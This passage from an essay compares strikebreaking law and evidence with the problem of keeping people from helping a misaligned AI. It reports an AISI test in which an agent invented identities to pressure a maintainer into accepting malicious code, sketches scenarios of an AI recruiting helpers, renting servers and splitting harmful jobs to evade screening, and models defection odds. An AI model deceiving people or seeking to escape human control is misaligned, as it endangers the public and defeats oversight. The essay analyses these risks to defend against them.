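*The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (Cramton and Tracy, 2000) studied over 300 major American strikes in the 1980s and estimated how likely each employer was to hire replacements. Employers were less likely to hire them when labour was scarce and when the strikers were more experienced. In the 1880s, by contrast, employers had used replacements about as often in good times as in bad.

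When a union's contract expires, its members can keep working while they bargain instead of striking, perhaps slowly or strictly by the rule book. Economists call this a holdout. It usually hurts the employer less than a strike, but the workers keep their wages and leave no jobs open for replacements. Cramton and Tracy found that unions struck less often when the risk of replacement was higher.

They estimate that a ban on replacements would have raised the frequency of strikes between 1982 and 1989 by 3 percentage points, or 30 percent, which implies a rise from about 10 percent of contract negotiations to about 13. The fear of replacement therefore seems to have prevented about three strikes for every ten that unions called. The federal agents who recorded the strikes of the 1880s had no way of counting strikes that were prevented.

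The estimate is projected from a decade when employers could legally replace strikers. Under a real ban, employers might have made better offers to avoid strikes they could no longer break, which would have made the increase smaller.

Singh and Jain report that Cramton and Tracy also found that strikes lasted 32 days when the employer hired no replacements, 70 days when it hired temporary ones and 217 days when it hired permanent ones. Replacements let an employer wait longer, but part of the difference must come from long strikes leading employers to hire replacements, since an employer has little reason to hire permanent staff during a strike that ends in a week.

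### What happened in Canadian provinces with bans

Quebec banned both temporary and permanent replacement workers in 1977, and British Columbia did so in 1993. Ontario passed a similar law in 1993, but a new government repealed it two years later. Managers could still do strikers' work in Quebec and British Columbia.

Quebec also forbade employers to use members of the striking workforce, while British Columbia let them use members who were willing to work. Quebec's rule removes the incentive to cross the picket line in Olson's account. In the earlier example of 100 workers, each was $1,970 better off crossing because he kept $2,000 in pay. If the employer can't let him work, he loses that pay whatever he does.

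Singh and Jain's review of the Canadian research gives little support to the idea that if replacements make strikes longer, banning them would make strikes shorter. One study of 3,347 union contracts found that strikes were more likely where replacements were illegal, and another, of 7,546 strikes between 1967 and 1985, found that strikes there lasted longer. Budd examined 2,042 contracts from about the same period, allowing for lasting differences between provinces, and found no significant effect on wages or on the frequency or length of strikes.

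These mixed results fit the war-of-attrition model. A ban, like strike pay, could make strikes shorter by leading the employer to give in sooner, or longer by encouraging the strikers to hold out.

Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy later studied the years 1967 to 1993 and found higher wages under bans, but also more and longer strikes. Higher wages would be the best sign that bans strengthen unions. But the results depend heavily on Quebec, where other things also changed after 1977, and Budd's calculations don't confirm them. Bans may well have helped Canadian workers, but these studies can't establish that.

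### Mexico's ban and the problem of enforcement

Mexico has banned replacements in lawful strikes since 1931. Throughout the twentieth century, government labour boards decided which strikes were lawful, and they often ruled against the strikers. When workers struck at the Modelo brewery in 1991, a board declared the strike unlawful, a court overruled the board, and a few weeks later the same court reversed its own ruling. The company fired all 5,200 strikers and hired replacements. After the strike failed, the company rehired all but about 100 of the most militant strikers.

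Legally, these workers had more protection than American workers did, but a ban helps strikers only if someone independent of the employer is willing and able to enforce it. In Mexico, even the brewery workers' own union confederation supported the company.

### Canada's federal ban

A Canadian ban on replacement workers took effect on June 20, 2025, and covers about a million workers in federally regulated industries such as banking and interprovincial transport. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Canada Labour Code related to replacement workers* explains that employers also can't let members of the striking group cross the picket line when all of them are supposed to stop work. A court can fine an employer that breaks the rules up to $100,000 a day. Employers may still use replacements to prevent serious danger to people, property or the environment, but must first offer the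 work to the strikers.

In September 2025, workers struck at Montreal Gateway Terminals, a company at the Port of Montreal, and five people from the offices on the same site took over some of the strikers' work. The union complained to the Canada Industrial Relations Board, which enforces the ban, and the Board dismissed the complaint early in 2026. According to Hicks Morley's *Federal Replacement Worker Ban* (2026), the Board held that the ban covered only certain categories of people, and that the union had to prove that a worker belonged to one of them. All five had joined the company before either side gave notice to bargain, so it didn't matter that they had learned the strikers' jobs later.

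The union did better at the Bank of Canada. On June 23, 2026, 49 employees in Ottawa and Montreal went on strike, and the bank used contractors from the security firm Garda to do their work. After 16 days the Board found that the bank had broken the law and gave it 48 hours to stop, according to *Major win*, an announcement by the strikers' union, PSAC. The bank evidently did not stop. Canadian HR Reporter's *Bank of Canada reprimand highlights limits of new rules for replacement workers* describes a second order and also mentions contractors from Pinkerton, the firm whose agents fought strikers at Homestead.

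The ban therefore puts the most pressure on employers that have few other people on site who can do the job. A lawyer for employers advised them to prepare by considering hiring extra staff outside the union before bargaining begins, much as the British government stockpiled coal before the miners' strike.

### The case for and against a ban

Employers argue that bans give unions too much power and will lead to higher wages and more strikes. In 1992 the Ontario Chamber of Commerce warned that unions would be able to "bankrupt any Ontario-based business virtually at will." Employers also worry about small firms, which have less money and stock to get them through a strike. They also claim the right, as property owners, to hire anyone willing to work.

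Unions reply that the right to strike is worth little if workers can lose their jobs for striking. They add that replacements bring violence to the picket line, and a study of 48 Ontario strikes in which some violence occurred found that replacements were the biggest factor. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argued in 1991 that permanent replacement tempts employers to provoke strikes to get rid of the union. This is plausible in Chun and colleagues' model, where an employer that wins never has to bargain again.

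The Chamber's warning seems exaggerated, because strikers go without pay and lose their jobs if the business fails. But as the lawyer Hugh Dyer told Canadian HR Reporter, strikers can take other jobs under the new law while their employer can't take on other workers. There is limited evidence on how bans affect employment. Budd found fewer jobs under a general ban, but his results for narrower bans were mixed.

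A possible compromise is to ban only permanent replacements. *Collective Bargaining or “Collective Begging”?*, a law review article on such bans, argues that workers shouldn't ordinarily lose their jobs for striking, but that strikes should still carry some risk for unions. Gramm and Schnell surveyed 53 American strikes and found that permanent replacements were no better than temporary ones at keeping a business running. If so, employers would lose little by giving up the right to make replacements permanent. But only 14 of those strikes involved replacements, too few to settle the matter.

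### AI at struck newspapers

All these laws assume that an employer needs people to do the strikers' work. In 2024, unions at three newspapers faced the possibility that management would use AI instead.

Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette went on strike in October 2022. On January 21, 2024, the paper printed an illustration made with AI. The union, the Newspaper Guild of Pittsburgh, filed a grievance and issued a statement, *AI Will Not Scab Us* (2024). According to the union, the company denied the grievance a few weeks later without giving a reason. A Common Dreams news report, also titled *AI Will Not Scab Us*, described this as apparently the first time the paper had used AI in place of a human strikebreaker.

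AI did very little to break this strike. The paper had hired at least 26 replacements by then, and Poynter, a journalism institute, reported at the start that about 40 of the union's 100 members would keep working. The paper never stopped publishing. Axios' *Post-Gazette strike ends as newsroom turns to rebuilding* (2025) reports that about two dozen strikers returned in November 2025 after a court ruled in their favour.

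Their victory didn't last. In January 2026 the owners announced that they would close the paper, and in the spring a nonprofit took it over with a smaller staff. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Venetoulis Institute Goes to Pittsburgh* (2026) reports the union's estimate that 80 percent of the former strikers got no job offer. The new owner's chief executive denied that strike history had affected hiring.

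More than 500 journalists at the Guardian in London began a 48-hour strike on December 4, 2024, over the planned sale of its sister paper, the Observer (Maher and Tobitt, 2024, *On the picket line at Guardian*). The journalists' union accused management of using AI tools to suggest headlines and describe photographs for blind readers. Management disputes the details (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026, *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*). In March 2026 the paper changed its rules to let staff use AI for some tasks of this kind, including suggesting photo descriptions, if a senior editor agrees.

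The third case was only an offer, made when technical staff at the New York Times went on strike the day before the American election of November 2024. 404 Media's *Perplexity AI Offers to Help New York Times With Tech Union Strike* reported that Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI company Perplexity, publicly offered to help the paper keep its election coverage available. He later said he had meant technical support on a busy day, not replacing anyone with AI. Vogt and Subasinghe, two lawyers for labour organisations, point out that technical support was the strikers' job.

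These cases show that employers may turn to AI during a strike, but they don't show that AI has ever decided a strike's outcome. They all date from 2024, and Scott reports in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI* that by April 2026 Fortune and Business Insider were using AI to write whole articles. Someone still has to check such articles for mistakes, which Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call a "verification tax." During a strike, managers and crossovers would have to do the checking, so a newspaper would probably still need some strikebreakers, but far fewer than before.

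### How much of the work a machine has to do

Calvete and Griebeler's model gives a rough idea of how machines weaken a strike. Suppose an employer will give in once it has lost half its normal output. If nobody can do the strikers' work, half the workforce has to strike. If software can produce 30 percent of normal output in their place, at no extra cost, 80 percent has to strike. With the costs used earlier, the union would have to raise the penalty it threatens crossovers with from $4,000 to $10,000.

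Once software can do more than half the work, even a strike that everyone joins cuts the employer's output by less than half, and the employer can outlast it. Fines, strike funds and loyalty can't win such a strike, because they only get more workers to join, and that gives workers leverage only while the employer needs their work. Many strikes in the 1880s also failed even though everyone joined, and Kimeldorf thought unions took root where strikers were hard to replace.

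This example treats all work as interchangeable. In practice, a few people may do work that everything else depends on, and they can keep their leverage long after software has taken over most other jobs. People who refused to work for a misaligned AI would have the same kind of leverage, but only over tasks that the AI couldn't do itself or give to another machine.

### Whether Canada's ban covers software

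Aird & Berlis' *Not a Blanket Prohibition* quotes section 94(4) of the Canada Labour Code, which forbids an employer to "use the services of any of the following persons" to do a striker's work and then lists only people.

| Who or what does the work in a full strike | Position under the federal ban |
|---|---|
| Staff hired before notice to bargain who normally work on the site | Allowed |
| Staff hired later | Banned |
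| Staff from another workplace | Banned |
| Outside contractors and other firms' employees | Banned |
| Volunteers, students and members of the public | Banned |
| Members of the striking group | Banned |
| Software run by existing staff | Not on the list, so probably allowed |
| Software run by an outside company | Unclear |

Since the Board refused in the Montreal case to read a general ban into this section, it would probably not treat a computer program as a person. A union would have a better argument if the employer paid an AI company to do the strikers' jobs, because the union could call that company a contractor. Neither the Montreal case nor the Bank of Canada case concerned software, so the Board has not yet decided the question. The employer could not hire a student to do strikers' work, but an office manager who has been there for years can probably do it with an AI program.

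### Automation as retaliation

American law lets employers replace strikers with people, but it is unclear whether they may replace them permanently with machines. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that an employer must have "legitimate and substantial business justifications" for refusing to take strikers back. Gantt, a Harvard law student, argues on the blog OnLabor that if an employer begins to automate strikers' jobs only after they walk out, the labour board should presume that the employer wants to punish them or break the union.

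The employer could answer this by showing that it had already automated much of the work before the strike, or that the technology had improved in the meantime. Gantt also considers an employer that argues the strike proved people cost more than machines. He would require that employer to show exactly which costs the strike had raised, and why automation made more sense after the strike than before.

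Under his proposal, an employer that gave a striker's job to another person could rely on Mackay, while one that gave the same job to software would have to prove its innocence. This difference is awkward but may be justified, because a replacement worker may quit and leave a place for the striker, while an automated job never becomes vacant. Even so, the rule would not stop an employer from using AI to get through a strike and then taking everyone back, which is closer to what the Guardian's journalists complained about. It would also give employers a reason to automate before a strike.

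Vogt and Subasinghe go further and argue that international law should forbid AI strikebreaking altogether. A committee of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, has long held that hiring people to break a lawful strike seriously violates freedom of association, except in essential services or a national emergency. They think the committee wants to protect the effect of the strike, so it shouldn't matter whether people or programs do the work. The committee has not yet ruled on a case involving AI. To do so, it would have to distinguish strikebreaking from the ordinary use of software. Reuters, for example, already uses AI to help publish some financial alerts within eight seconds, and it would be odd to call those programs strikebreakers just because a strike had begun.

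### AI clauses in union contracts

A union can also try to settle the question before any strike by negotiating limits on AI in its contract. In the 1960s, American dock workers' unions similarly won job security for their members in an agreement on new machinery.

In March 2026, about 2,400 mental health workers at the health care company Kaiser Permanente struck for a day in Northern California, partly because they feared that AI would replace therapists. More than 23,000 nurses joined them, according to the Associated Press' *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* (2026). Kaiser said the fear was unfounded, and it was not using AI for therapy at the time. A union negotiator had told the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI, protesting potential job losses* (2026) that the company planned to "reduce their need for human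 workers."

Journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, struck for 24 hours in April. They wanted a promise that AI would not replace their jobs. Management said it was too soon to know how AI would affect the work, and that it would not "make promises we can't responsibly keep." In Italy, the main journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers would not accept basic rules on AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*.

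Union contracts can limit how employers use AI, but unions still have to enforce them. The chief of staff for local news at the American newspaper chain McClatchy said the company would put reporters' names on AI-generated articles wherever a union contract didn't forbid it, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Nurses in New York City struck for 41 days from January 10, 2026, and won a three-year contract with safeguards against AI. About three months after they returned, the Montefiore hospital gave notice to 12 nurses whose job was to show insurers that patients' care was necessary, according to Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. The union says AI software replaced them, in breach of the contract. The hospital calls the union's claims inaccurate and says the software helps with paperwork.

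Those 12 nurses could hardly have won a strike alone if software could do their work. They could hope for protection because they struck alongside nurses who cared for patients, and the hospital couldn't replace those nurses with software. Workers an employer still needs can use their leverage to protect those it doesn't, but they have to get a promise of protection, and someone to enforce it, before their own work becomes replaceable too.

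## Which union tools could hold people back from siding with an AI

Nobody has a record of people knowingly helping an AI to defeat other people, so nobody can measure what would hold them back. The evidence is limited to the analogy with strikes and a few observations from 2026. Some of these observations are about employees of AI companies who acted together, and others are about AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that tried to get people to do things for them.

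### Collective action at AI companies

On July 28, 2026, employees of rival AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case AI systems begin to design their own successors faster than people can control them.

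Signing the AI workers' open letter was far less risky than striking. As Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Most signatories therefore had little reason to fear for their jobs. The letter may still help them coordinate, because each now knows how many colleagues and employees of rival companies share their concern. But it doesn't show how any of them would respond to an offer from an AI.

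The companies are in a similar position to Olson's strikers. One that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. A company that keeps racing may make a misaligned AI more likely, but it isn't knowingly helping one.

Employees at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have come closest to an organised refusal of work. In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at its British offices voted 98 percent in favour of seeking union recognition. They want Google to stop supplying AI to Israel and the U.S. military and to give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* also reports that staff were considering "research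 strikes," in which they would avoid work likely to bring major improvements to Google's AI products.

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a mediator, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks left staff dissatisfied. On November 12, the unions asked a government arbitration body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report. By December 1, about 1,200 employees expected to vote soon. Steinhorn writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the company thinks a union could bargain only over matters like hours and holiday pay, not over which projects people work on.

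A right to refuse would let an employee who suspected that an AI was dangerous stop working on it and keep his job, but this would help only if he wanted to stop. The campaign shows that some well-paid people will take risks over how their work is used. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part, resigned because she thought DeepMind's military contracts required too little human oversight. But the campaign's opponent is the employer, and the people most open to an AI's offer may be those who would never join such a campaign.

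Companies can also act as strikebreakers by taking on work that another company's employees oppose. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google let a Pentagon contract lapse in 2019 after staff protests, and the software company Palantir took it over. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist the same pressure. Both companies made deals with the Pentagon anyway. Similarly, if a careful company refused to run a dangerous AI, a less careful one might run it instead.

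Other disputes were closer to ordinary labour conflicts. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that over 1,600 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's use of data from their computers to train AI. In September, about 14,000 security guards employed by outside contractors at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other firms authorised a strike (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026). The vote doesn't show whether the guards would help an AI, but they control who enters the buildings, so a guard might be as useful to an AI as a researcher.

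### AI agents that hire and pressure people

RentAHuman, a website that opened to the public in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do things in the physical world. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for paid manual labor tasks*. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 tasks on the site, which had a median price of $25 and drew 50,953 applications in total. About a third of the tasks came through software connections rather than the web page, though a person could have been behind any of them. The site labelled almost every requester as human, so applicants couldn't tell who they would be working for.

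An AI agent named Adi offered WIRED reporter Reece Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's offices. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

An AI with a little money can evidently find willing workers fast. But most of them wanted a small sum for an errand that looked harmless, and many may have thought a human was paying. They resemble the men who came to the Newark foundry in 1881 without knowing about the strike. Those men turned back when they learned of it. Nobody has tested how many of the AI's workers would do the same if they learned that the job would help an AI against other people.

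An AI can also encourage someone who already means harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot in December 2021 that he intended to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this very wise and assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge considered the chatbot's encouragement part of the reason for the crime. But the plan was Chail's own, and he wasn't helping the chatbot to gain anything.

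The clearest case of an agent putting pressure on someone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

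AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It also couldn't tell to what extent the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but it was a refusal of suspicious code, not of an offer to join the winning side. Someone who helps an AI in return for a promise already knows that the AI is acting suspiciously, so being more vigilant would make no difference.

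### Control of entry

A closed shop was powerful because workers had to belong to the union to get a job. The same method could work against an AI's helpers only if they needed permission to hold the positions that let them help it. Governments could license people who work in advanced AI laboratories or run the largest computing centres, and take the licence away from anyone who helped an AI escape human control.

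Losing a licence would be a weak punishment for someone who expects the AI to win, because he wouldn't expect to need the licence much longer. Licensing would do more good by limiting how many people could help the AI. Laboratories could strengthen that limit by requiring two people to approve any dangerous step, so that an AI would have to win over both.

Many useful favours need no special access, though. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, imagines an AI that asks its human allies to rent servers and buy property for it. The property would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might have trouble noticing anything wrong. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. To prevent this, companies that rent out computing power would have to check who their large customers are and what they do with it. Checks in one country would achieve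 little if a company in another country didn't make them, just as a union agreement with one employer had little effect on a crossover who could find the same work with another.

Online marketplaces could also screen out harmful jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 tasks as likely abuse, such as opening fraudulent accounts or getting around identity checks. Only one of the 52 was a false alarm. The marketplace had no such screening at the time. But an AI could get past such rules by splitting a harmful job into harmless pieces and hiring a different person for each.

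Whoever grants licenses can abuse that power, as some unions abused their control over entry to their trades by keeping Black workers out. A licensing body could shut out critics of the AI companies, or protect the companies from new competitors. It would need clear rules and a right of appeal.

### Money for people who refuse or report

A fund like a strike fund could support employees who resign from an AI company because they think its work is dangerous, or who report wrongdoing and need a lawyer. Some of them have a lot to lose. Liguori published her DeepMind contract, which forbade employees to speak negatively about the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that after Liguori's campaign, DeepMind began considering changing this clause for people who had already signed.

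A fund of this kind would have trouble competing even with an ordinary employer. According to Lovely, DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised pay for the founders and their staff, and the founders stayed.

An AI could promise much more than Google. Suppose a fund offers a researcher $600,000 to resign and report what he knows. If an AI promises him $50 million, and he thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it will win and keep its word, the promise is worth $1 million to him on average. The AI can double that at no cost by promising $100 million, while the fund needs real money to raise its offer. So the fund can't outbid the AI for someone who believes the promise. It may do better by making people doubt the promise, or by reaching them after they notice a problem but before an AI offers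 them anything.

Rewarding people who report that an AI tried to recruit them looks more promising than paying people who merely refuse. It is also cheaper, since most people will never be approached. The reward would be certain and immediate, whereas the AI could keep its promise only if it won. Investigators would have to deal with false reports, because anyone could invent a conversation with an AI to collect the money.

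### Stigma and criminal law

Neighbours can shun someone who helps an AI, as the mining villages shunned strikebreakers, only if they find out what he has done. Even then, he could claim he thought he was working for an ordinary company, and on a site like RentAHuman this might well be true.

People could also apply the stigma too widely. If critics call everyone who works with AI a traitor to humanity, the word will lose its force, as "scab" did in Nottinghamshire when pickets used it for the whole county. A narrower norm would condemn only those who knowingly help an AI escape control or attack people. Most employees of AI companies could support that norm, and they are best placed to notice a colleague breaking it.

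Violence against suspected helpers would be a crime and would probably do harm. Strikers sometimes beat up the wrong man, and an AI's helper would be much harder to identify than a miner going through a gate. Violence would also discredit people who were trying to restrain AI by lawful means. The legitimate way to frighten would-be helpers is to prosecute those who knowingly assist an AI's attack.

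Krook explains that in English law, an accessory must have intentionally encouraged or assisted a crime, knowing the facts that made it criminal. This fits the distinction between a knowing defector and someone an AI has tricked. But the law expects the main offender to be human. If a man rents a server that an AI then uses for an attack, he has assisted something that the law treats as software and can't convict. A court might still hold him responsible for the attack, but legislators could remove the doubt by making it a separate offence to knowingly help an AI escape control.

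Krook goes further and proposes some offences that don't require proof of intent. Taskers, the people who carry out jobs for an AI, would be liable for risks that are common knowledge. Such offences might make people ask more questions before accepting a strange job. They could also punish people who had been deceived, and would give them a reason to hide what they had done once they realised. An offer of immunity, which helped the Sheffield inquiry, might be more useful.

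In Calvete and Griebeler's model, crossovers faced a penalty only if the strike succeeded. Stigma and criminal law have a similar weakness. If a helper expects 20 years in prison if humans win and nothing if the AI wins, and he thinks the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning, his expected sentence is two years, and it shrinks further as the AI's chances improve. To avoid this problem, police would have to catch helpers before the outcome was decided.

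### Bans on accepting help

The ban on replacement workers has no direct equivalent for a misaligned AI that has escaped its makers' control. Such an AI would have no address or bank account in its own name, so a labour board could not realistically order it to turn its helpers away.

A ban could still bind the companies around the AI. The law could bar companies from letting their agents hire anyone unless a named person took responsibility for the job, and could require the marketplace to tell workers when the requester was an AI. These rules would help honest people recognise when they were dealing with an AI. They wouldn't stop an agent that lies about itself, as the one in AISI's test did when it invented identities.

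*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) shows that the marketplaces already collect a good deal of evidence about who did what. The paper audits 981 listings from May 2026, nearly all from RentAHuman. Of the 779 that offered actual tasks, 37 percent required a photograph as proof of the work and 31 percent required proof of identity. Requesters ask for such proof to avoid paying for work that wasn't done. Investigators could use the same records to trace an AI's helpers, as long as the AI hired them openly.

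### Inclusion

An AI might look for people with a grievance like that of the Black workers unions had shut out. Karnofsky imagines it telling potential allies that it will probably end up in charge and will then treat them better. This offer would appeal most to people whom others treat badly.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give a simple account of why such people might stand aside. Their model concerns people who resist companies that replace human workers with AI, but the reasoning carries over. Each member can pay a cost *c* now to make the movement more united, which raises its chance of winning from *q*<sub>0</sub> to *q*<sub>1</sub>. If *B* is what victory is worth to the member, counting future years at a discount, it pays to join when

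(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*B* > *c*.

Suppose joining costs $2,000 and unity raises the chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent. Someone who would gain $10,000 from victory joins, because he can expect an extra $3,000 by doing so. Someone who would gain only $4,000 stays out, because he can expect only $1,200. Someone who would gain $10,000 but thinks unity would raise the chance only to 25 percent also stays out, because he can expect only $500. Park and Tegmark call one cause of such disunity "defeatism" and another "collaborationism." They also allow *B*, the gain from victory, to be negative for people who would be worse off if their own side won.

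Inclusion affects *B*. Governments could share the gains from AI widely and help people who lose their jobs to it, so that more people have something to lose if an AI takes over. Bansal reports that companies have laid off close to 400,000 tech workers since 2025, and some former Oracle employees say the company used them to train AI systems and then fired them. These workers have a grievance and technical skills. There is no sign that any of them would help an AI, and those who have spoken out are mostly angry about AI. Still, it would be unwise to give skilled people reason to feel they have no stake in the future.

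A fairer society wouldn't win over everyone. Someone who wants power for himself has no grievance to remove, and neither does someone who sincerely believes that AIs deserve to replace humans.

### When the stronger side no longer needs workers

Most strikes end with both sides back in the same workplace. The employer will still need workers next year, so it has some reason to keep its promises and avoid making lasting enemies. A struggle with a misaligned AI might leave nothing to bargain over afterwards. People who lost control to an AI might never get a second chance, whereas a union that loses can strike again ten years later.

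An AI might also need human labour only for a short time. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* argues that AI researchers are now among the most powerful workers in the world, but are working to make themselves unnecessary. Lovely writes that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage first and everyone else will lose theirs afterwards. Some DeepMind employees gave Steinhorn the same reason for forming a union now, before the company can claim that AI has made them replaceable. Liguori thinks a strike would hurt the AI companies badly because their systems need constant maintenance, though she added that nobody was close to calling one.

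Even while an AI depends on people, it may have no reason to treat them well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a model of natural selection to examine when AI behaviour that benefits humans can last. An AI gives something up to behave this way. If all AIs benefit equally from human goodwill, those that contribute nothing do better overall than those that help. This is the free-rider problem again, with AIs as the free riders. Helpful AIs can compete only if people reward them specifically.

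In a strike against an AI, then, refusing to work with any AI would be a poor strategy. People would have to withhold their help from AIs that seemed dangerous and give it to those that had proved safe. They would need to tell the two apart, and a misaligned AI would have good reason to look safe. This leverage is also limited in the model, because losing human help matters less to an AI that can recover from setbacks without it.

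### Why a few helpers might be enough

A union only has to keep enough workers on strike that the employer can't run the business. An AI might need just a handful of people to rent servers or open a door, so a level of loyalty that would easily win a strike might not stop the AI at all.

Take 1,000 people, each with a 1 percent chance of defecting, and suppose that they decide independently. On average, 10 of them defect. If it takes 400 crossovers to break a strike, the strike is as safe as anything can be. But if an AI needs only five helpers, the chance that it gets them is

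1 − Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>4</sup> C(1000, *k*) × 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>1000−*k*</sup> ≈ 0.97.

The sum adds up the chances that exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 people defect, and C(1000, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 1,000.

| Chance that each person defects | At least 1 defects | At least 5 defect | At least 400 defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | 97% | practically zero |
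| 0.5% | 99% | 56% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.4% | practically zero |

Among 1,000 people, cutting each person's chance of defecting from 1 percent to 0.1 percent makes five defections very unlikely. But an AI on the internet can look for helpers among far more people. With 10,000 people at 0.1 percent each, the chance of at least five defections is again 97 percent. Fines, funds and stigma can make people less likely to defect, but hardly enough to prevent five defections in a large population.

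The best reply is that a misaligned AI would have to find and approach these people secretly, and anyone it approached could report it. In a strike, by contrast, workers who cross the picket line come to the employer, which has no need for secrecy. Suppose that the people the AI approaches are as likely to report it as to accept, and that the rest do nothing. The chance that it gains five helpers before the first report is then one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent. If people are ten times as likely to report as to accept, the chance falls to about 1 in 160,000.

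This makes reporting much more important against an AI than it was in a strike, where everybody could see who went in to work. It also means that people who refuse but say nothing help less than they may think. The AISI case offers some support for this. The agents' unauthorised behaviour began on July 25, AISI's monitoring detected suspicious traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits, though, that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, and a more careful agent might have left fewer traces.

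The AI could also read people's messages and approach only those it expected to agree. If nine people accepted for every one who reported it, it would have a 59 percent chance of finding five helpers before the first report. And a report helps only if somebody believes it and can act on it in time.

The AI may also need help from particular people, because a thousand strangers willing to rent it a server can't get it into a laboratory's most secure network. If only 50 people can, and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting, the chance that at least five defect is about 1 in 7,000. This low chance is the strongest argument for control of entry. But if the AI needs only one of them, its chance is still about 40 percent. It would also try hardest to persuade those 50, and if it could raise each person's chance of defecting to 10 percent, it would probably get at least five.

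The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, which strikers did not. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that an AI comes to look unbeatable, that 10 percent of people defect if it does, and that nobody defects otherwise. Each person's overall chance of defecting is still 1 percent. The chance of at least five defections falls from 97 percent to about 10 percent, but if the AI does come to look unbeatable, around 100 people defect. It would then matter a great deal whether people believed the AI was bound to win.

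### Whether an AI would pay its helpers

People who side with an AI for a reward have no guarantee of getting it, because no court could enforce the promise once the AI had taken over. The AI might also distrust people who had already changed sides for gain. Employers often dropped the people who helped them break strikes, including Bergoff's recruits and the working miners of Nottinghamshire, even though those employers were still subject to the law.

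RentAHuman is a small example of this. Rogers earned nothing in two days there. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 tasks marked as completed, but 35 of them had no record of a worker. They think some requesters may have used applicants' efforts and then closed the task without paying, though the records could also be poor.

If people understood this, many of those tempted by an AI's promise might refuse it. Telling them would take little effort, and the Fall River organisers set a precedent when they sent notices to other mill towns. The argument is weaker with someone who feels sure the AI will win, because he may think that a helper has only a 5 percent chance of good treatment but that everyone else has none.

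The AI might also have reason to keep its word for a while, since cheating its early helpers would deter any others it needed later. It could instead pay in advance, with money it had earned or stolen, so that helpers wouldn't need to trust it. But the payment would have to reach them through a bank or an exchange, where investigators might find it before the AI had won.
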